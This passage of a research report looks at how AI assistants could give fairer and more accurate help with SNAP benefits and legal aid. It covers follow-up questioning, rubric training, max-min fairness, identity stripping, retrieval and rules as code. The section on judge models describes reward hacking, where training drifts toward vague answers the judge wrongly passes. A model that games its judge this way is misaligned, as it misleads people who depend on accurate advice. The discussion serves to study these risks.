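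They trained a small model this way to take requests for images and then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. People got images closer to what they wanted, with fewer questions and in less time. *SpeakRL* (2025) also reports better results from shorter dialogues. Shorter dialogues matter for a worried person on a phone. If each question made 5% of the remaining users give up, about 23% of users would have given up after five questions.

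The skill is less certain to carry over to an eviction. Someone can see at once that a picture is wrong and say what it should show, but a tenant may not know what kind of tenancy they have. The method also needs complete cases, so that some of the facts can be hidden. Programmers have many of these, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) made thousands of training examples by deleting information from real bug reports. Legal aid files are confidential, but *LexPilot*'s cases came from published court judgments, which could supply training material for disputes over rent and debt.

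Better questions would mainly reduce the difference in use, because a person would no longer need to know in advance which facts matter.

### Follow-up questions in Oregon

The best evidence from a real legal service concerns FETCH, software that the Oregon State Bar uses to refer people to lawyers. FETCH reads a description of a problem, asks follow-up questions and picks a legal category. Three cheap models propose the questions and another merges them. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) report in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* that staff who tried an early version disliked its jargon and its questions about things the person had already said.

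The researchers rewrote the instructions twice, first to stress plain language and then to add examples of good and bad wording. An experienced attorney who compared the two sets of questions said she usually liked neither. Staff were happy only after the researchers replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5, at a projected cost of about $300 a year. The researchers haven't yet scored the new questions for readability, so this is only the staff's impression.

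Researchers tested whether FETCH's questions uncovered useful facts in 200 invented scenarios. Each scenario had an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the legal category. In one, the hidden fact was that a person with a knee injury had been hurt while stocking shelves at work. In 69% of the scenarios, FETCH asked a question that would bring out the hidden fact, but the results varied greatly by subject.

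| What the hidden fact helps to decide | Times a question brought it out (of 20) | Right category afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's or landlord's case | 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Custody or child support | 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Debtor's or creditor's case | 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Bankruptcy or debt collection | 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Workplace or other injury | 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Domestic violence | 2 | 2 of 2 |

FETCH did well on tenancy and less well on debt. It almost never asked people who wanted a divorce whether their partner was abusive, although experts recommend asking this in every family case. A fixed list of screening questions would be more dependable here than relying on a model to generate them, and Steenhuis and Harvey are considering one. A tool for tenants could likewise always ask when a notice arrived.

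The injury cases show that a good follow-up question doesn't help if the model doesn't use the answer. In 14 of the 19, FETCH kept the case under workers' compensation even after the answer showed that the person was a contractor or off duty. Overall, the follow-up questions corrected 18 wrong categories and changed four right ones to wrong ones. The gain may be smaller in real use, because the simulated applicants always disclosed the relevant fact when asked, and a real person who is afraid of a partner may not.

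### Training on experts' lists

A programmer's test suite can score thousands of practice attempts without anyone reading them. A program can check simple facts about benefits in almost the same way. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 1* gives a few lines of code that pass an answer if it contains "$292", which was the correct benefit amount at the time. But the code would also pass an answer that mentioned $292 only to call it out of date, and it would fail correct answers once the amount changed.

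A rubric can cover a whole answer. To train a model on one, a developer has the model write several answers to the same SNAP scenario, and a judge model marks each against the rubric. If the rubric has six points and four answers meet five, three, three and one of them, their scores are 0.83, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.17, with an average of 0.50. Training then makes the first answer more likely because it scored above the average, and the last one less likely because it scored below.

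Giving every item equal points would teach a model the wrong priorities, since an answer could miss the filing deadline and still score five out of six. If the deadline counted for five points and the other items for one each, the same answer would score 50%. Rubrics can also subtract points. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal consultation, deducts three points when questions about safety or feelings take up so much of the conversation that facts such as who signed the contract are left out. That rule makes sense for a sales dispute, but a model trained on it might learn to avoid asking about abuse, a question FETCH already omits.

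The judge model's mistakes are a greater danger. Vals AI's judge disagreed with experts on about a fifth of the points it marked. If the mistakes are random, better answers will still score higher on average, and training will mostly just be slower. Consistent mistakes would do more harm. For example, if the judge tends to pass a vague sentence such as "deadlines may apply" where the rubric requires a date, training will produce more vague sentences.

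The Oregon study offers a mild example. As the researchers revised the instructions, the share of question sets passed by their judge model rose from 83% to 90%. But the attorney saw no improvement, preferring the earlier of the two revisions in 79 comparisons and the later one in 64, a gap small enough to be chance. The judge was GPT-5-nano, which had also helped write the questions. The researchers made only two rounds of changes, whereas training would make thousands of small adjustments towards whatever the judge rewards. A developer can limit the damage by having experts regularly mark fresh answers and stopping training when their marks no longer rise with the judge's.

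Rubrics for testing models on legal work already exist. On *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates consultations with clients, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 for legal reasoning. In one failure it illustrates, a model accepts a client's mistaken theory and then asks only questions that would confirm it. *Asking What Matters* used rubric-style rewards for training, but on software tasks. The rewards were meant to stop a model from asking generic questions or asking for details it already had.

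A large company could afford an equivalent for SNAP. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, 1,000 scenarios would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, and someone would have to update them whenever the rules changed. Rubrics are the most direct way to reduce differences in the quality of help between tasks. They could also reduce differences between users if developers scored the same scenario with different askers and penalised answers that left out an option other askers were given.

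### Protecting the smaller group

Rubrics suit questions with right answers, but people can reasonably disagree about an answer's length, tone or level of detail. On these matters, a reward model trained on their pooled choices can hide a minority's preference. Recruiting more varied annotators helps only a little if training still averages their choices.

The max-min rule is an alternative. For each possible answer, it finds the group that values the answer least, and it picks the answer for which that lowest value is highest. In symbols, it chooses the answer *y* that maximises

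min over groups *g* of *U_g*(*y*)

where *U_g*(*y*) is how much group *g* values the answer. Suppose one group makes up 90% of users and another 10%.

| Answer | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.740 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

Averaging picks A and max-min picks C. Choosing C over A lowers the larger group's score by 0.15 and raises the smaller group's by 0.40, which seems fair if A is a dense page of text that the smaller group can't read. Averaging would also pick C if the smaller group made up more than about 27% of users.

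But if C weren't available, max-min would rank D above A. The larger group would lose 0.55 so that the smaller one could gain 0.05, which few people would defend. Scoring each answer by the midpoint between its average and its lowest value avoids this. A then scores 0.47, C scores 0.62 and D scores 0.25, so C still ranks first and A ranks above D.

Max-min also needs more data. Out of 1,000 ratings, the smaller group would supply only about 100, and matching the larger group's 900 would take 800 more. Dividing people into more groups makes the problem worse. If 20 groups all really chose an answer 60% of the time and each supplied 100 ratings, the lowest group's rate would typically appear to be about 51% by chance alone, and training would then try to correct a disadvantage that didn't exist.

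Max-min may help when answers suit some users better than others, but it is a poor remedy for mistakes about the law. In the debt lawsuit example, the few annotators who know Washington's deadline would value the answer with the wrong date at zero, so max-min would reject it if the developer had put those annotators in their own group. But a developer who knew which annotators to group could ask them for the date. Max-min would also reject a correct answer if a group was confident that it was wrong.

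### Removing details about the user

If an assistant gives a worse answer to the same question when the user mentions leaving school early, software can delete that detail before the message reaches the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in three steps in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They first find statements of identity in a message and have a language model judge whether removing each one would change the information needed for an answer. Another model then rewrites the message without the irrelevant statements, and the assistant answers the new version. Optionally, a model then adapts the answer's wording to the user, and a check confirms that the meaning hasn't changed.

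If a user writes, "I left school at sixteen and I've been sued over a credit card in California. How long do I have to reply?", the software should remove the mention of schooling before it drafts an answer, so that everyone's answer starts from the same question. It could then simplify the language of the draft without leaving out that the court fee may be waived.

The researchers tested three open models with 18 identities, including people with different levels of education and people without a job. They measured how far each model's score for each identity was from its average across all 18.

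| Test | Average reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 77% |
| Difficult general knowledge | 89% |
| Ambiguous questions | 73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 57% |

Instructing the models to ignore identity worked much less reliably, and on harmful requests it widened the gap by 32%. With the new method, Llama 3.3 70B answered about as accurately as when users gave no identity (80.5% compared with 80.3% on misconceptions).

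Most of the gaps were small to begin with. Llama's scores on misconceptions were 0.89 percentage points from the average, and the method cut this gap to 0.15. The largest gap was 4.48 points, for gpt-oss-20B on general knowledge. The researchers also found signs that Llama's internal representations of the facts were equally good for every identity, which suggests that the identities affected its answers more than its knowledge.

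In benefits cases, the same details often decide the answer. Since the 2025 act, the age of a parent's child determines whether SNAP's time limit can apply, so a parent who asks about the work rules and mentions having a 14-year-old is supplying a relevant fact, even if it may seem like small talk. To keep that detail, the model that screens the message must already be able to apply the rule. People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of them, but identity seldom mattered to those questions. If a third of SNAP messages contained a decisive detail and the software dropped 3% of those details, about 1% of users would lose a fact they had correctly supplied. That could easily do more harm than the small gaps the method removes.

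A safer version for benefits would remove only details like former jobs and schooling, and keep anything the rules might use, such as age, disability, household and immigration status. The method also handles only what people state outright, so it wouldn't help a migrant who gets a worse letter because of weak written English. Zhang and colleagues didn't test large commercial models.

### Giving assistants the rules

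None of these methods gives an assistant the state rules it needs to explain what Missouri does with unused benefits. One common way to supply those rules is retrieval, which GOV.UK Chat uses to answer from official guidance.

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments that Georgetown University researchers ran with SNAP and Medicaid rules, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The work finished in February 2025, so the scores are out of date, but some of the failures are still instructive.

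When GPT-4o could search state SNAP manuals, its answers averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy but only 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness. When asked who could get SNAP in Georgia, it listed being aged 53 to 59 and fit for work among the criteria. It had apparently mistaken a passage about a work programme for the rules of SNAP as a whole. A 40-year-old who needed help buying food and believed this answer wouldn't apply for SNAP.

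Retrieval worked much better when the researchers specified exactly what to find. They gave GPT-4o a form with blanks for items such as the income limit and the length of approval. Without the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right in the three states tested. With them, it filled in almost everything correctly. One exception was Georgia's approval period, which GPT-4o filled in even though the documents supplied didn't include it. The researchers warn that retrieval can encourage this, because models tend to respond as if the answer were somewhere in the text. Any such tool needs a tested way to decline to answer when the information is missing.

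The format of the manuals matters too. California's SNAP manual ran to 1,395 pages, and Georgia's was split across many separate files. Part of California's Medicaid plan was a scan with revoked rules crossed out in pen, and text-extraction software could easily miss those marks. Oklahoma publishes its whole administrative code as web pages, and the researchers recommend that other states do something similar and include the date each policy takes effect.

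Vals AI also suggests that states publish a file called llms.txt, which lists the pages that models should treat as authoritative and can include instructions on when to refer people to a hotline. Maryland is one of only two US states and territories that use one. The file costs almost nothing, but it helps only if assistants follow it. Publishing a manual is more useful because caseworkers, legal aid staff and claimants can also read it.

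Access to official text doesn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-4o-mini still made mistakes about eviction law, and GOV.UK Chat made mistakes about tax. Retrieval reduces the difference in performance between tasks when it comes from missing or outdated information, but not when it comes from misreading the text.

### Turning rules into code

Another approach is to write the rules as a program that works out the answer, so that the assistant only collects the facts. In the last Georgetown experiment, GPT-4o wrote code to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. The program was unstable and gave wrong results when the instruction was short, and was partly correct when it was detailed. When the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the policy, outline the logic and then write the code, it lost details at each stage and the program didn't run. For example, the outline exempted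 every carer without checking whether the person in their care was under six or incapacitated.

Current models write code far better, so the same experiment would probably go better today. But the researchers also lacked test cases written by policy experts, which a better model doesn't supply. Without them, nobody can tell whether a program that runs without errors is refusing people who qualify.

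PolicyEngine already maintains tax and benefit rules as code. In February 2026, *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) set out a comparison of models working alone with models that can use PolicyEngine's calculator. The answer key comes from the same calculator, so a model that entered every fact correctly would score 100%. The comparison can therefore show whether models use the tool properly, but not whether its rules are right. The best model working alone also reached 95.0% in September, leaving little room for improvement on that test.

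The stronger argument for a calculator is that people can inspect it and it gives the accountant and the cleaner the same amount when their circumstances are the same. But it can't prompt people about a forgotten expense or explain how to reschedule an interview.

### Announcements and results

Code for America's partnership with Anthropic, announced in May 2026, begins with a tool for caseworkers called the SNAP Policy Navigator. The tool connects Claude to policy documents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data. According to the announcement, its answers will be based on verified federal, state and county policy. Levinson (2026), in *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI*, says the sources include federal regulations and selections from state manuals, so coverage may be uneven at first.

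The plan addresses a real weakness. However, Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* calls the Navigator a first pilot, and neither that document nor the announcement gives figures for accuracy, time saved or benefits paid. Correct suggestions might not be enough, since caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment often rejected them.

Other projects, including GOV.UK Chat and Citizens Advice's Caddy, have published measurements. FETCH combines models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and its published results include its failures on domestic violence as well as its successes.

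Code for America helped develop the Public Benefits Bench, so it already has a suitable test for the Navigator. The result would be more convincing if an outside group ran the test, with scenarios the Navigator's developers hadn't seen and caseworkers who had to decide whether to believe the answers.
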